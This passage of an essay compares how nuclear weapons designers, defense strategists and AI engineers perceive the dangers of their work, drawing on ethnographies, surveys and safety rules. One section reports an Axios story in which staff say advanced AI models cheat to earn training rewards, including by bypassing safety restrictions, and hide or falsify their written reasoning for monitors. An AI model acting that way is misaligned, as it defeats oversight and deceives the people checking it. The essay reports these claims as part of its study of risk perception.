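Designers competed to have their ideas tested. They proposed ways to get more explosive power from less plutonium or to fit a weapon into a different shape, and review committees accepted only a few. A designer whose idea was accepted might spend 18 months preparing for an explosion that was over almost instantly. In the last weeks before a test, people worked 70 or 80 hours a week, and some slept on cots in their offices.

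At the Nevada test site, everyone said "device" rather than "bomb." Crews loaded the device into a large canister and lowered it down a deep hole. The canister also held instruments that had to measure the explosion in the instant before it vaporized them. The crews filled in the hole, then everybody went to a control room and watched needles flicker on oscilloscopes. Usually the ground above the explosion collapsed into a crater within a few hours. By Gusterson's figures, a test in the late 1980s cost up to $50 million and there were about 18 a year.

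In Gusterson's account, predicting the result of a nuclear test was difficult, and designers had good reasons to doubt their predictions. If the device exploded with the force they had predicted, they learned that they had understood the physics, and their colleagues learned that they were good at the job. After many such tests, designers felt they knew from experience, not just in theory, that competent people can control a nuclear weapon. Gusterson thinks this was how the scientists convinced themselves, at a deep unconscious level, that they controlled the weapons and not the other way around.

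He then argues that the feeling of control spread from the device to deterrence. Nobody can test deterrence by trying to make it fail, because failure would mean nuclear war. A nuclear test was the closest substitute, because experts deliberately released an enormous force and it did what they expected. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of the book, quotes his description of tests as a "symbolic simulation" of "the system of deterrence itself". If experts could manage the explosion, it was natural to feel that they could also manage the standoff between the superpowers, and that the bombs would therefore never be used.

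This reasoning is partly sound. Deterrence requires leaders on both sides to believe that the weapons work. *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002) quotes a Los Alamos expert who wrote in 1987 that this belief "rests solely on assurances given to those leaders by scientists". A successful test therefore made deterrence a little more credible. But it did not affect whether a president would believe a false alarm or misread a threat, and a designer who correctly predicted the size of an explosion could still misjudge the chance of a war.

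Gusterson thought the designers were much weaker on politics than on physics. In his experience, they assumed that the current international order was permanent and that Americans, unlike others, could be trusted with nuclear weapons. One designer told him that the United States had made no commitment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to end the arms race. Gusterson was so angry that he photocopied the treaty and mailed it to him.

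Gusterson inferred that tests produced the designers' calm. They told him about the long hours, the excitement and the letdown afterward, and they said they were sure that nobody would use the weapons, but he connected the two himself. He also told Dreifus that, in the end, "scientists just like to do experiments". It would have been useful to compare designers who had carried out many tests with laboratory employees who had never worked on one, such as accountants. If the accountants were just as calm, the tests could not be the main explanation. Tests could also go badly wrong, as Castle Bravo did, and those should have made designers less calm.

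Gusterson himself reported that seeing an explosion did not reassure everyone. He compared three scientists who had watched above-ground tests. One described a "very spectacular result". Another found it stunning but also had a "very heavy feeling", and his misgivings about the work never quite went away. The third, who saw a smaller explosion from the same distance, crouched in terror and urinated in his pants. He eventually stopped working on nuclear weapons. A researcher who interviewed only serving designers would have missed him and concluded that people who see nuclear explosions stay calm.

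According to Yee, Gusterson's book ends with fourteen pages of responses from nine of his subjects, including laboratory workers, local church leaders and antinuclear activists. Few authors give the people they have analyzed that much space. Still, nine people's responses cannot settle whether he was right about the unconscious minds of designers.

Hugh DeWitt, a physicist who worked at Livermore and often criticized it, agreed that the weapons physicists were calm but explained it more simply. In *At Peace With the Bomb*, he wrote that they "lose no sleep" and are generally not very concerned about how a particular warhead might fit into a usable weapons system. On his account, they may not need to believe deterrence is under control, because they seldom think about it. Most of the scientists Gusterson interviewed mentioned what their bombs might do to people only in passing, which partly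 supports DeWitt's explanation.

*Inside the Bomb Factory* praises Gusterson's book for its sympathy toward the designers but objects that he refuses to judge between them and their opponents. He treats the two sides as cultures with competing truths, which can explain why the designers felt safe but does not establish whether they were.

### Becoming calm without a test

Carol Cohn had a similar experience with people who did not build weapons. In 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers at a summer workshop taught by "defense intellectuals", civilian strategists who work out how to deter or fight a nuclear war. She was appalled by how calmly they discussed it and stayed for a year at a university center to find out how they could think that way.

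Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, attributes much of defense intellectuals' calm about nuclear war to their vocabulary. A "clean bomb" is one that releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Dead civilians are "collateral damage". "Fratricide" means that one warhead destroys another from the same side, and the vocabulary describes weapons as being killed more often than people. Cohn learned the acronyms and, to her dismay, enjoyed using them. Speaking the language gave her a feeling of control that she called "cognitive mastery", and the more she spoke it, the less nuclear war frightened her.

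She gives two reasons. Learning the language was hard, so she focused on decoding it rather than on the war it described. The language also reflects the point of view of those who use the weapons. It has terms for keeping radios working after an attack but none for what a burned survivor sees.

Cohn's account supports Gusterson's claim that a sense of mastery replaces fear, but she gained that sense without going near a test, and so did Gusterson. After years among the scientists, he no longer had his bad dreams, and he told Dreifus that he had absorbed their ease with the bomb. If spending time and talking with weapons experts could have this effect on an antinuclear activist, the tests were probably only one source of the designers' calm.

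The selection of calm people into weapons work cannot explain these changes, because Cohn and Gusterson were frightened or appalled when they arrived. Something similar happened to Colleen Larkin, who read Cohn's article as a student, was somewhat repulsed by the world it described and now studies nuclear strategy. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) admits feeling frustrated when outsiders recoil from the jargon and drop out of the conversation. Three scholars' accounts of themselves are a small sample, and all three chose to stay. Larkin adds that the vast majority of people in the field want to reduce nuclear dangers, so their composure does not mean they are indifferent.

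The anthropologist Joseph Masco studied what weapons scientists at Los Alamos could see and feel in their work. *The Nuclear Borderlands* divides the history into above-ground tests from 1945 to 1962, underground tests from 1963 to 1992, and computer simulations and smaller experiments after that. Designers in the first period felt the heat and the shock wave, those in the second watched instrument needles move, and those in the third look at a screen. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, which quotes Masco's work at length, the weapons came to seem less threatening once scientists no longer witnessed detonations. The scientists talked about old warheads as if they were elderly patients, with "checkups", "birth defects" and eventually "autopsies".

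Masco and Gusterson agree that tests shaped how designers felt about the bomb, but disagree about why. Gusterson argues that tests reassured designers because the devices worked as predicted. Masco argues that designers' distance from the explosion made the bomb seem more harmless. If Gusterson is right, designers should have lost some confidence when testing stopped in 1992, whereas Masco's account implies that the bomb should have seemed more harmless than ever.

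Both things may have happened, because they concern different kinds of confidence. Laura McNamara worked inside Los Alamos for six years from 1997, which gave her much better access than Gusterson had. She too describes tests as rituals in which experts showed their mastery of the technology. Her *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) reports that designers and engineers worried about losing their skills and about whether anyone could still vouch for the weapons. Engineers called themselves dinosaurs, and one asked her how to save a dying culture. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that Gusterson heard much the same at Livermore, where the scientists' greatest fear was that their community would disappear. While outsiders feared that the bombs would go off, many people inside the laboratories feared that the bombs might one day fail to work.

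The designers also recognized the risk of technical error. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer code is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of having excellent judgment. Gusterson recalls the remark in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, where he also wonders how far anyone can trust the simulations. The designers' doubts, like those of MacKenzie's missile engineers, were about whether a weapon would perform, not whether anyone would use it.

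### Engineers who see the risk but cannot act on it

Commercial engineers seem to have a different problem, which is acting on risks they already recognize. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, September 2026) reports on in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organizations. Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist at the university, led the study. The engineers could readily name risks such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions, systems that nobody can explain, and automated judgments in matters that seriously affect people's lives. Many also described safeguards they wanted to build but felt unable to.

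The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers blamed deadlines, commercial pressure, box-ticking compliance and reward systems that favored speed over careful work. Vlasceanu says raising concerns harmed people professionally. The researchers call the result "compliance theatre", in which an organization advertises its commitment to ethics without consistently practicing it. Vlasceanu concludes that more ethics training for individual engineers won't help, since they already know and care.

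That conclusion may be too strong. People who agree to a long interview about AI ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. An engineer who says "I knew, but I couldn't do anything" may have objected strongly and been overruled, or may never have raised the matter, and researchers can't determine which by interviewing only the engineer. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of interviewees, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings.

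An older study suggests that some organizations also prevent awareness of risks. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed people about how they look for possible failures in AI systems. They approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections, and only eight took part. Two of them asked to see the questions beforehand to get approval to speak. The researchers suspected that people were nervous because knowing about a risk can create legal liability.

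The researchers heard that organizations had been discouraged from looking for hazards, so that nobody could later say the organizations had known. One safety-minded engineer complained that colleagues withheld details because they thought the safety team wasn't technical enough. Another team left a designer out of discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". But one participant had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this was, and the study predates the current generation of AI companies' products. Still, it shows that what engineers know about a danger depends partly on whether their employer wants to find out.

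### Models that staff do not want to release

Staff at the frontier AI companies have described much larger dangers than the serious but familiar harms in the Manchester interviews. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by the news site Axios on November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

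The sources blamed two technical problems. The first arises from reinforcement learning, which companies use to improve models by having them learn through trial and error and rewarding them for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety restrictions. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide it or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

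Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debate whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and employees at more than one company felt executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of the model. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security, and might slow down or hold back again even if that hurt the company.

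Neither company dismissed the worry. Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Leaders and staff both talk about the danger, as Bénabou would expect. But some staff still think their executives underestimate it, which looks more like MacKenzie's certainty trough.

Mills's report is good evidence of a serious dispute, but only weak evidence of how many people are on each side. Two dozen people are a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and some of her sources may not work there. "Many" could mean a few dozen employees or most of them. People who think the models are fine also have less reason to talk to a reporter.

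### What each group fears, and how much control it feels

Livermore's designers and Mills's sources both learned about their products from tests, but the tests were more reassuring to the designers. A nuclear device could not recognize a test and change its behavior, so when one exploded as predicted, the designers had good reason to think they understood it. A capable AI model may pass a safety test because it is safe, or because it has worked out what the testers want to see. Staff who believe the second explanation is possible are not very reassured by a good result. Some of the models' recent successes have alarmed these staff, because the models' abilities shocked the people who made them.

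The weapons designers could also tell themselves that nobody would use what they built. That argument isn't available to people at an AI company, because the company makes money only when people use its models. As Anthropic pointed out in its reply to Mills, even holding a model back from the public would not be like leaving a warhead in storage, because the company would still use the model for its own work.

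The two groups also worry about different things. The weapons scientists generally trusted their own government with the bomb and worried about the Russians, or about other countries getting one. Mills's sources worry about the model itself and about their own executives. The engineers in the Manchester study mostly seem to know which safeguards they want, but they lack the authority to add them. Better technology might help Mills's sources, but it would do little for an engineer whose manager won't allow time for testing.

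Who volunteered to speak could account for some of the contrast between Gusterson's calmer weapons scientists and Mills's worried AI workers, so the contrast may not show that weapons work makes people complacent or that AI work makes them afraid. Gusterson's method favored people who were comfortable enough with their work to spend an evening explaining it to a friendly outsider, while Mills's favored people who had something to warn the public about. An anthropologist who moved in with AI engineers and joined their basketball team might meet many who were calm. A reporter looking for worried people at Livermore in 1987 could have found the misgivings that Gusterson recorded, and perhaps more.

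When Gusterson arrived, Americans had been testing nuclear weapons for more than 40 years, and designers could inherit a settled way of thinking about them. AI staff in 2026 work on systems that change from month to month, so they might be better compared with the physicists at the first nuclear test in 1945. One of those physicists said it was like standing at the first day of creation, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, thought of a line from Hindu scripture about becoming death.

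Most of the detailed evidence on designers comes from two American laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos. The reviewer in MIT Technology Review says that earlier books about weapons sites, including his own, described a similar mix of technical passion and political silence, so Livermore was probably not unusual within the United States. Gusterson also interviewed a handful of Russian designers in the 1990s. In UBC Anthropology's *I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists*, he says he mistakenly saw them more as a variety of weapons designer than as Russians. Applying findings about weapons designers to AI companies is a much larger extrapolation, because the work is different too.

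## Surveys of what workers believe

Gusterson and Mills could not tell how common the opinions they recorded were. Survey researchers can estimate this better because they choose whom to ask. Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke (1994) surveyed laboratory staff, critics of nuclear weapons and the general public between June 1993 and March 1994, and compared the three groups in *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment*.

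### One questionnaire and three groups

The researchers mailed their questionnaire to randomly chosen technical staff at four national laboratories, and 1,226 people answered. They mailed the same questionnaire to randomly chosen members of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which grew out of student activism at MIT in 1969 and has long criticized US nuclear programs, and 1,155 replied. They also telephoned 1,301 randomly selected households with a shorter version.

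The researchers chose laboratory staff and members of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) for contrast, expecting the first group to lean toward nuclear weapons and the second to lean against them. The UCS sample therefore does not represent scientists in general. The public sample is the better benchmark, though only about a quarter of the households the researchers tried to reach completed the interview.

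Sandia and Los Alamos were the only two of the four laboratories that normally worked on weapons. Just over a quarter of the laboratory replies came from the other two, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Berkeley. Livermore, where Gusterson did his fieldwork, declined to take part, as did four other laboratories. The overall response rate was 53 percent, but it was 70 percent at Sandia and only 30 percent at Los Alamos, so more than half of the laboratory replies came from Sandia.

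Sandia also paid for the survey, and several of its employees contributed to it. The authors worked at universities, and some of their findings were somewhat inconvenient for a weapons laboratory. About two-thirds of the laboratory staff wanted less spending on developing and testing new nuclear weapons. But Sandia engineers answering a survey their employer had paid for might still have preferred to sound reassuring.

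### Their own weapons and other people's

The questionnaire asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, the risk to society from making, testing, transporting, storing and dismantling US nuclear weapons, and from storing the leftover radioactive material. It also asked how likely it was that US forces would use a weapon without the president's authorization within 25 years, and how likely an accidental nuclear explosion was. The average of the eight answers formed an index of management risk, meaning the danger of having and handling the weapons.

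A separate index of external threat covered nuclear war, the spread of weapons to more countries, and nuclear terrorism. Two more indexes measured how useful people thought the weapons were for national security and how much they thought defense work benefited the country's economy.

| Average score, 0 to 10 | Laboratory staff | UCS members | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management risk | 3.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
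| External threat | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Usefulness for national security | 7.0 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Domestic economic benefit | 5.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Laboratory staff rated management risk about half as high as the public and the UCS did (3.2 and 2.9 points lower, respectively), but they rated external threat 0.7 points higher than both. A survey question asking these groups whether nuclear weapons are dangerous would therefore need to specify whose weapons.

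The laboratory staff's higher score for external threat should be read with care, because three of the six questions behind it asked how the breakup of the Soviet Union had changed a danger, not how large the danger was. Laboratory staff stood out on those three. About half of them thought the United States had become more likely to end up in a nuclear war, compared with about 40 percent of the public and slightly under a third of UCS members. A laboratory employee who had never been very afraid of the Soviet Union, and was now a little more worried, could easily score higher than someone who had been frightened all along. On the current threat of nuclear terrorism, the public was more worried than either group of scientists. The safer conclusion is that laboratory staff took foreign dangers about as seriously as other people did.

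Nonresponse is unlikely to explain the gap in management risk for these four laboratories, but it could explain the gap in external threat. For the true laboratory average on management risk to match the UCS figure of 5.9, the 47 percent who did not answer would have had to average about 9.2 out of 10, which is hard to believe. For the external threat gap to disappear, they would have had to average only 5.4, which is quite possible.

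The survey's wording may have enlarged the management gap. Before the survey, the researchers held three discussion groups, with members of the public, scientists who supported nuclear weapons and scientists who criticized them. Almost everyone in all three groups agreed that the United States managed its weapons safely, yet the public in the survey rated management risk 6.2 out of 10. The discussion groups had only 26 members in total and may have been unusual. But someone who hears "the risks to society" of transporting nuclear weapons may also think of how terrible an accident would be, and give a high number without believing that one is likely. An engineer might be more inclined to consider how likely an accident is.

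One question came close to testing the theories about years without serious accidents. The researchers asked both groups of scientists whether the rarity of serious accidents in US management of nuclear energy was a strong argument that the technology is safe. About 71 percent of laboratory staff and 24 percent of UCS members agreed. By the standards of high-reliability research, the laboratory staff's answer is slightly worrying. However, the question was about nuclear energy, and people can treat a good record as evidence of safety and still check the equipment.

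Laboratory staff were split over whether weapons production had damaged the environment, with 39 percent seeing significant harm and 46 percent seeing little or none. A substantial majority wanted more money for research on making existing weapons safer. They may have been concerned about safety, or they may have wanted funding for their own field, since weapon safety is one of Sandia's main jobs.

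### How much of the gap could knowledge explain?

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues suggested that the ratings might be low because laboratory staff know more about the safeguards. To test this, they asked both groups of scientists to rate their own scientific knowledge of nuclear technology from 1 to 7, then fitted a straight line for each group relating knowledge to perceived management risk. They did not ask the public to rate their knowledge, so this explanation can only be tested on the gap between laboratory staff and the UCS.

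If *K* is a person's rating of their own knowledge, the fitted lines are:

- laboratory staff: perceived risk = 5.0 − 0.4 × *K*
- UCS members: perceived risk = 6.6 − 0.16 × *K*

In both groups, people who thought they knew more saw less risk. Even among people who thought they knew the least, the two groups saw different levels of risk, and this gap widened as self-rated knowledge increased.

| Self-rated knowledge | Laboratory staff | UCS members | Gap |
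|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (little) | 4.6 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 7 (extensive) | 2.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

A laboratory employee's predicted rating falls by 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 points from the bottom of the knowledge scale to the top, which is less than the 2.9-point gap between the groups. Knowledge therefore could not have produced the whole difference, even if every laboratory employee had been at the top of the scale and every UCS member at the bottom. The laboratory employee who claims the least knowledge should still see less risk than the UCS member who claims the most.

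The groups' average knowledge ratings were much closer than that. A fitted line of this kind passes through the group's averages, so each group's average knowledge rating can be calculated from its average risk rating. It is about 5.0 for laboratory staff and 4.4 for the UCS. At 0.4 points of risk per point of knowledge, this difference of 0.6 accounts for about a quarter of a point out of 2.9. Rounding in the published figures could raise that to roughly 0.8 at most.

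Respondents rated their own knowledge, so confidence may explain both high knowledge scores and low worry. Self-rated knowledge may also reflect how closely people worked with weapons. The laboratory sample ranged from weapons engineers at Sandia to scientists at Berkeley who had nothing to do with warheads, and the engineers presumably rated their knowledge higher.

Among laboratory staff, people who rated their own knowledge higher thought nuclear weapons more useful, but among UCS members, such people thought them less useful. This is even harder to reconcile with the idea that facts settle the matter. Knowledge of the same physics seems to have moved the two groups' views in opposite directions, or at least failed to bring them together.

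Knowledge of secret information could still explain part of the remaining difference, because the survey did not measure it. Some of what might reassure a person about a warhead is secret, such as exactly how its safety devices work, and a UCS member could be an expert on nuclear technology without knowing any of it.

### Trust, politics and the choice of job

Trust does much better than knowledge. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues asked how far people trusted various sources to give reliable information about nuclear weapons, from 0 to 10. They averaged trust in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the national laboratories' scientists into an "establishment" score, *E*. Trust in watchdog groups and the mass media became a "nonestablishment" score, *N*. The fitted equations were:

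- laboratory staff: perceived risk = 3.9 − 0.31 × *E* + 0.31 × *N*
- UCS members: perceived risk = 6.5 − 0.51 × *E* + 0.15 × *N*

If a laboratory employee and a UCS member both rate their trust in each kind of source at 5, the equations predict 3.9 for the employee and 4.7 for the UCS member. The gap between them is then 0.8 points, down from 2.9. Other plausible trust scores give a gap of around 1, so about two-thirds of the difference between the groups is associated with whom they trust.

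A single survey cannot show whether trust leads people to see less risk. The authors think people's opinions move toward those of the sources they trust, which is reasonable, but people who have already decided that the weapons are safe also have a good reason to trust officials who agree. The establishment score includes trust in scientists at the national laboratories, so laboratory staff were partly rating themselves and their colleagues. The two trust scores together accounted for 24 percent of the variation in perceived risk among laboratory staff, but only about 6 percent among the public.

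Politics is another possible explanation. Of the laboratory staff, 48 percent identified as Republicans and 29 percent as Democrats. Among UCS members, 6 percent were Republicans and 67 percent were Democrats, while the public divided almost evenly. Gusterson had met many Democrats at Livermore, but that was a different laboratory, and he did not count them.

The public rated management risk slightly higher than the UCS did, whereas its ratings should have fallen between those of the two groups of scientists if politics explained them. The public did fall in between on the usefulness of nuclear weapons, so politics may explain opinions about the weapons' purpose better than it explains fear of handling them. The comparison isn't perfect, because the public sample also had less education and a different mix of occupations, and earlier research had found more concern among less educated people.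 Still, *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) reported a similar result from surveys in Colorado and New Mexico. Political ideology was an important predictor of how risky state legislators thought nuclear waste was, but not of how risky scientists thought it was.

The remaining possibility is that people who were already calm took the jobs. There is some hint in the answers that temperament matters, since laboratory staff who worried more about pesticides and nuclear power plants also worried more about managing weapons. But people who persuaded themselves after they were hired that the work was safe, as Akerlof and Dickens would predict, would give the same answers as people who were calm all along.

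Surveying new recruits and then surveying them again ten years later would help to separate these explanations, but the later surveys in the series did not do this. Herron and Jenkins-Smith questioned 2,490 members of the public in 1995 for *Evolving perceptions of security*. Gilliom's *Public perspectives on nuclear security* describes a further round with the public, state legislators and scientists from a national directory. Neither round included a sample of laboratory staff.

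The 1993–94 figures also cannot show whether makers have more doubts than their managers, as MacKenzie's certainty trough implies, because the published averages combine people who mostly managed with people who mostly built things. The laboratory staff spent on average about 31 percent of their time on supervision and administration.

### Stricter rules than their own best guess

Laboratory staff were more cautious about safety rules than their low estimates of danger would suggest. Nobody knew for certain how small doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer, and the survey described three possibilities. There might be a threshold below which radiation does very little harm. The harm might be proportional to the dose at every level (the linear model). Or small doses might do more harm than the linear model predicts. Respondents from the two scientific groups chose the possibility they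 thought most likely to be correct, and then the one they thought the government should assume when it set safety standards.

Seventy percent of the laboratory staff thought the threshold model was most likely, but only 28 percent wanted standards based on it. Forty percent preferred standards based on the linear model, and 20 percent wanted the strictest option.

In *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) reexamined these answers from respondents with a master's degree or a doctorate. Excluding those who said they didn't know, 53 percent of the laboratory scientists and 50 percent of the UCS scientists wanted a standard stricter than their own best estimate. Less than 1 percent in either group wanted a looser one.

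The similarity is striking because the two groups disagreed about so much, but it is partly a result of their different starting points. More UCS members already thought that small doses are unusually harmful, and people who think so have no stricter option to move to, so the laboratory scientists had more room to move. After these shifts, only 17 percent of the laboratory scientists wanted the strictest standard, compared with 36 percent of the UCS scientists.

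Barke and colleagues then asked which scientists made the shift. Among those who thought the threshold model most likely, each extra point on a seven-point scale of egalitarian views multiplied the odds of choosing the strictest standard, rather than keeping the threshold, by about 1.35. Scientists were less likely to choose the strictest standard if they thought it acceptable for society to impose risks on people without their consent, or if they wanted experts to decide such questions. Once the researchers accounted for these values, belonging to a laboratory rather than the UCS made no detectable difference. Left-right ideology didn't matter either. Together, the values and background characteristics explained less than a fifth of the variation.

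This suggests that asking how much risk a scientist would impose on a stranger is more informative than asking where the scientist works, at least for this kind of decision. The employer may still have had an influence, because working at a laboratory for twenty years could change a person's values.

Respondents could also favor caution on a questionnaire without having to pay for it or accept a stricter rule that would slow their own work. Barke and colleagues cite a government estimate that the cost of the planned nuclear waste repository in Nevada would rise from $35 billion to over $1 trillion if the permitted dose fell from 100 millirem a year to less than 10.

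The staff's caution looks sensible in hindsight, because in 2005 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence for the linear model had grown stronger, though uncertainties remained. Most of the laboratory staff had guessed that small doses were safer than the committee thought, but about 60 percent had wanted standards at least as strict as the linear model implies. An outsider who judged them by their estimates would have expected them to support looser rules than they did.

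### The same profession with different employers

Comparing weapons engineers with members of a campaigning organization mixes up the effects of employer, training and politics. A better way to isolate the employer's effect is to compare people in the same profession who work for different employers.

In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers, mainly about nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and they objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Whatever their field, scientists who worked for universities or for state and local governments tended to see greater risks than those who worked for federal organizations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants.

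These seem to be the same scientists that Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed for their Sandia-funded report, which covered 570 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and 441 in New Mexico. Both states had large federal nuclear sites and years of public argument about nuclear waste. Scientists there had probably thought about the subject more than most, and a federal employer in New Mexico could well be a weapons laboratory. Employers may not have the same effect where nuclear waste is less contentious.

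Toxicology provides a comparison from commercial work. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarizes a 1992 study by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic that surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities or government did.

The most interesting result was about animal tests, which toxicologists use to judge whether a chemical will harm people. Toxicologists in industry were somewhat more confident than their colleagues that the tests worked. But when the question specified that a test had found evidence that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to humans. A general difference in trust in animal tests should have shifted both answers in the same direction. The industry toxicologists seem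 to have trusted the method in general but doubted it when it found evidence of harm.

That looks a lot like the motivated belief that Bénabou modeled. A kinder interpretation is that industry toxicologists may have seen more chemicals that caused tumors in rats at enormous doses but turned out to be harmless to people. Neil and colleagues do not say how large the difference was, and they think this kind of "affiliation bias" arises naturally when the science is ambiguous. Weak evidence leaves more room for an employer's interests to affect how people interpret it.

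*Evaluating Chemical Risks* found the same pattern in Britain, where toxicologists in industry had more favorable attitudes to chemicals than academic ones. In Canada, *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that toxicologists' technical judgments were also associated with where they worked, as well as with their gender and general view of the world. None of these surveys can separate the employer's influence from selection. They are also not direct evidence about engineers, since most toxicologists assess products that other people have made.

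### What technology workers have been asked

Surveys of technology workers have mostly asked different questions. In 2019 Doteveryone, a British think tank that has since closed, asked about 1,000 technology workers in the United Kingdom whether they had seen decisions about a technology that could have negative consequences for people or society. Twenty-eight percent said they had, as did 59 percent of those who worked on AI.

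The AI workers were only part of the sample, so their figure is less reliable. If there were 100 of them, for instance, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, even with random selection. They would still be well above technology workers in general. But the question was about what people had seen, not how dangerous they thought their product was. AI workers might have seen more bad decisions, or they might have been quicker to recognize one because newspapers were running many stories about biased algorithms at the time. The survey also predates ChatGPT and most products from today's frontier AI companies, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

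In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of how AI professionals at US companies felt about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. Most respondents were positive or neutral, though many people had expected hostility after the public protests at Google over a military contract. Respondents were more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses. The survey is evidence against the idea that commercial engineers are generally averse to military work. However, willingness to take a job is a poor measure of perceived danger, since the weapons designers Gusterson studied were willing too.

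A more recent survey, reported by the Pew Research Center in 2025, does separate companies from universities. It covered about 1,000 AI experts in the United States, whom Pew found through their work at AI conferences. The experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public was. But about 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about 40 percent of those at private companies. The difference is in the same direction as in the toxicology surveys, although the company experts were partly judging their own employers, a problem similar to the one that arose when laboratory staff rated their trust in laboratory scientists.

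Pew's category of "private companies" is much broader than the handful of firms that train the most capable models. Conference lists also omit most of the people who run training, build products or handle security, and their coverage is especially poor for companies that publish little of their research. Pew asked its questions in 2024, and models have become far more capable since.

No published survey seems to have drawn a random sample of staff from the frontier AI companies, so the proportion who think their models are dangerous is unknown. Such a survey would need the companies to cooperate, as Sandia and Los Alamos did and Livermore did not. The contrast between management risk and external threat would be worth testing there too, because an employee might trust the safeguards at their own company but be alarmed by a competitor's, or by China's, and a general question about AI risk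 would not reveal the difference.

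## Design requirements and release rules

Written safety rules are another kind of evidence. Frontier AI companies publish some, and the American weapons program has been writing them for much longer. The people who write a rule have to decide which accidents to name and how much risk to accept. The rule doesn't prove that they were afraid, since they may have been thinking of lawyers or Congress.

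### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion produced more heat than the hot air lost, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked the calculations and thought this extremely unlikely. Oppenheimer was still worried enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project.

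Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a 1946 Los Alamos report. They compared the energy that the air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation over a range of temperatures. Although they deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts much more readily than anyone expected, the losses were always larger. The margin was smallest at about 100 billion degrees, where the losses were 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. They also identified another cooling effect that would widen the margin.

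The figure of 1.6 compares two amounts of energy and is not a probability. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million. Bethe later replied that no such probability had existed, because ignition was impossible.

Bethe was right about the physics, but experts can be sure of a calculation and still get it wrong. Castle Bravo exploded with two and a half times the force its designers expected, and an error that large would have exceeded a margin of 1.6. Konopinski and his coauthors called further work "highly desirable" a year after the first bombs exploded.

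### Always and never

A nuclear weapon has to explode whenever the president orders it to and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because the two requirements conflict. A switch that blocks an accidental explosion can also jam and block an intended one.

Crews could store the nuclear core of the first bombs separately and insert it shortly before use. In the late 1950s the United States moved to weapons with the plutonium sealed inside the high explosive. These weapons were ready for immediate use, but a fire, a fall or a stray bullet could now set off the explosive around the plutonium.

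Such an accident need not cause a nuclear explosion. In normal use, detonators fire the explosive at more than one point at the same time, so that it squeezes the plutonium evenly. An accident will probably start at a single point, and the uneven blast should blow the plutonium apart before much of a chain reaction develops.

Designers call a weapon one-point safe if an explosion that starts at any single point has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. During the test moratorium of 1958–61, Los Alamos physicists checked some designs with about 35 very small experiments. They began with too little nuclear material for a dangerous chain reaction and added a little more each time.

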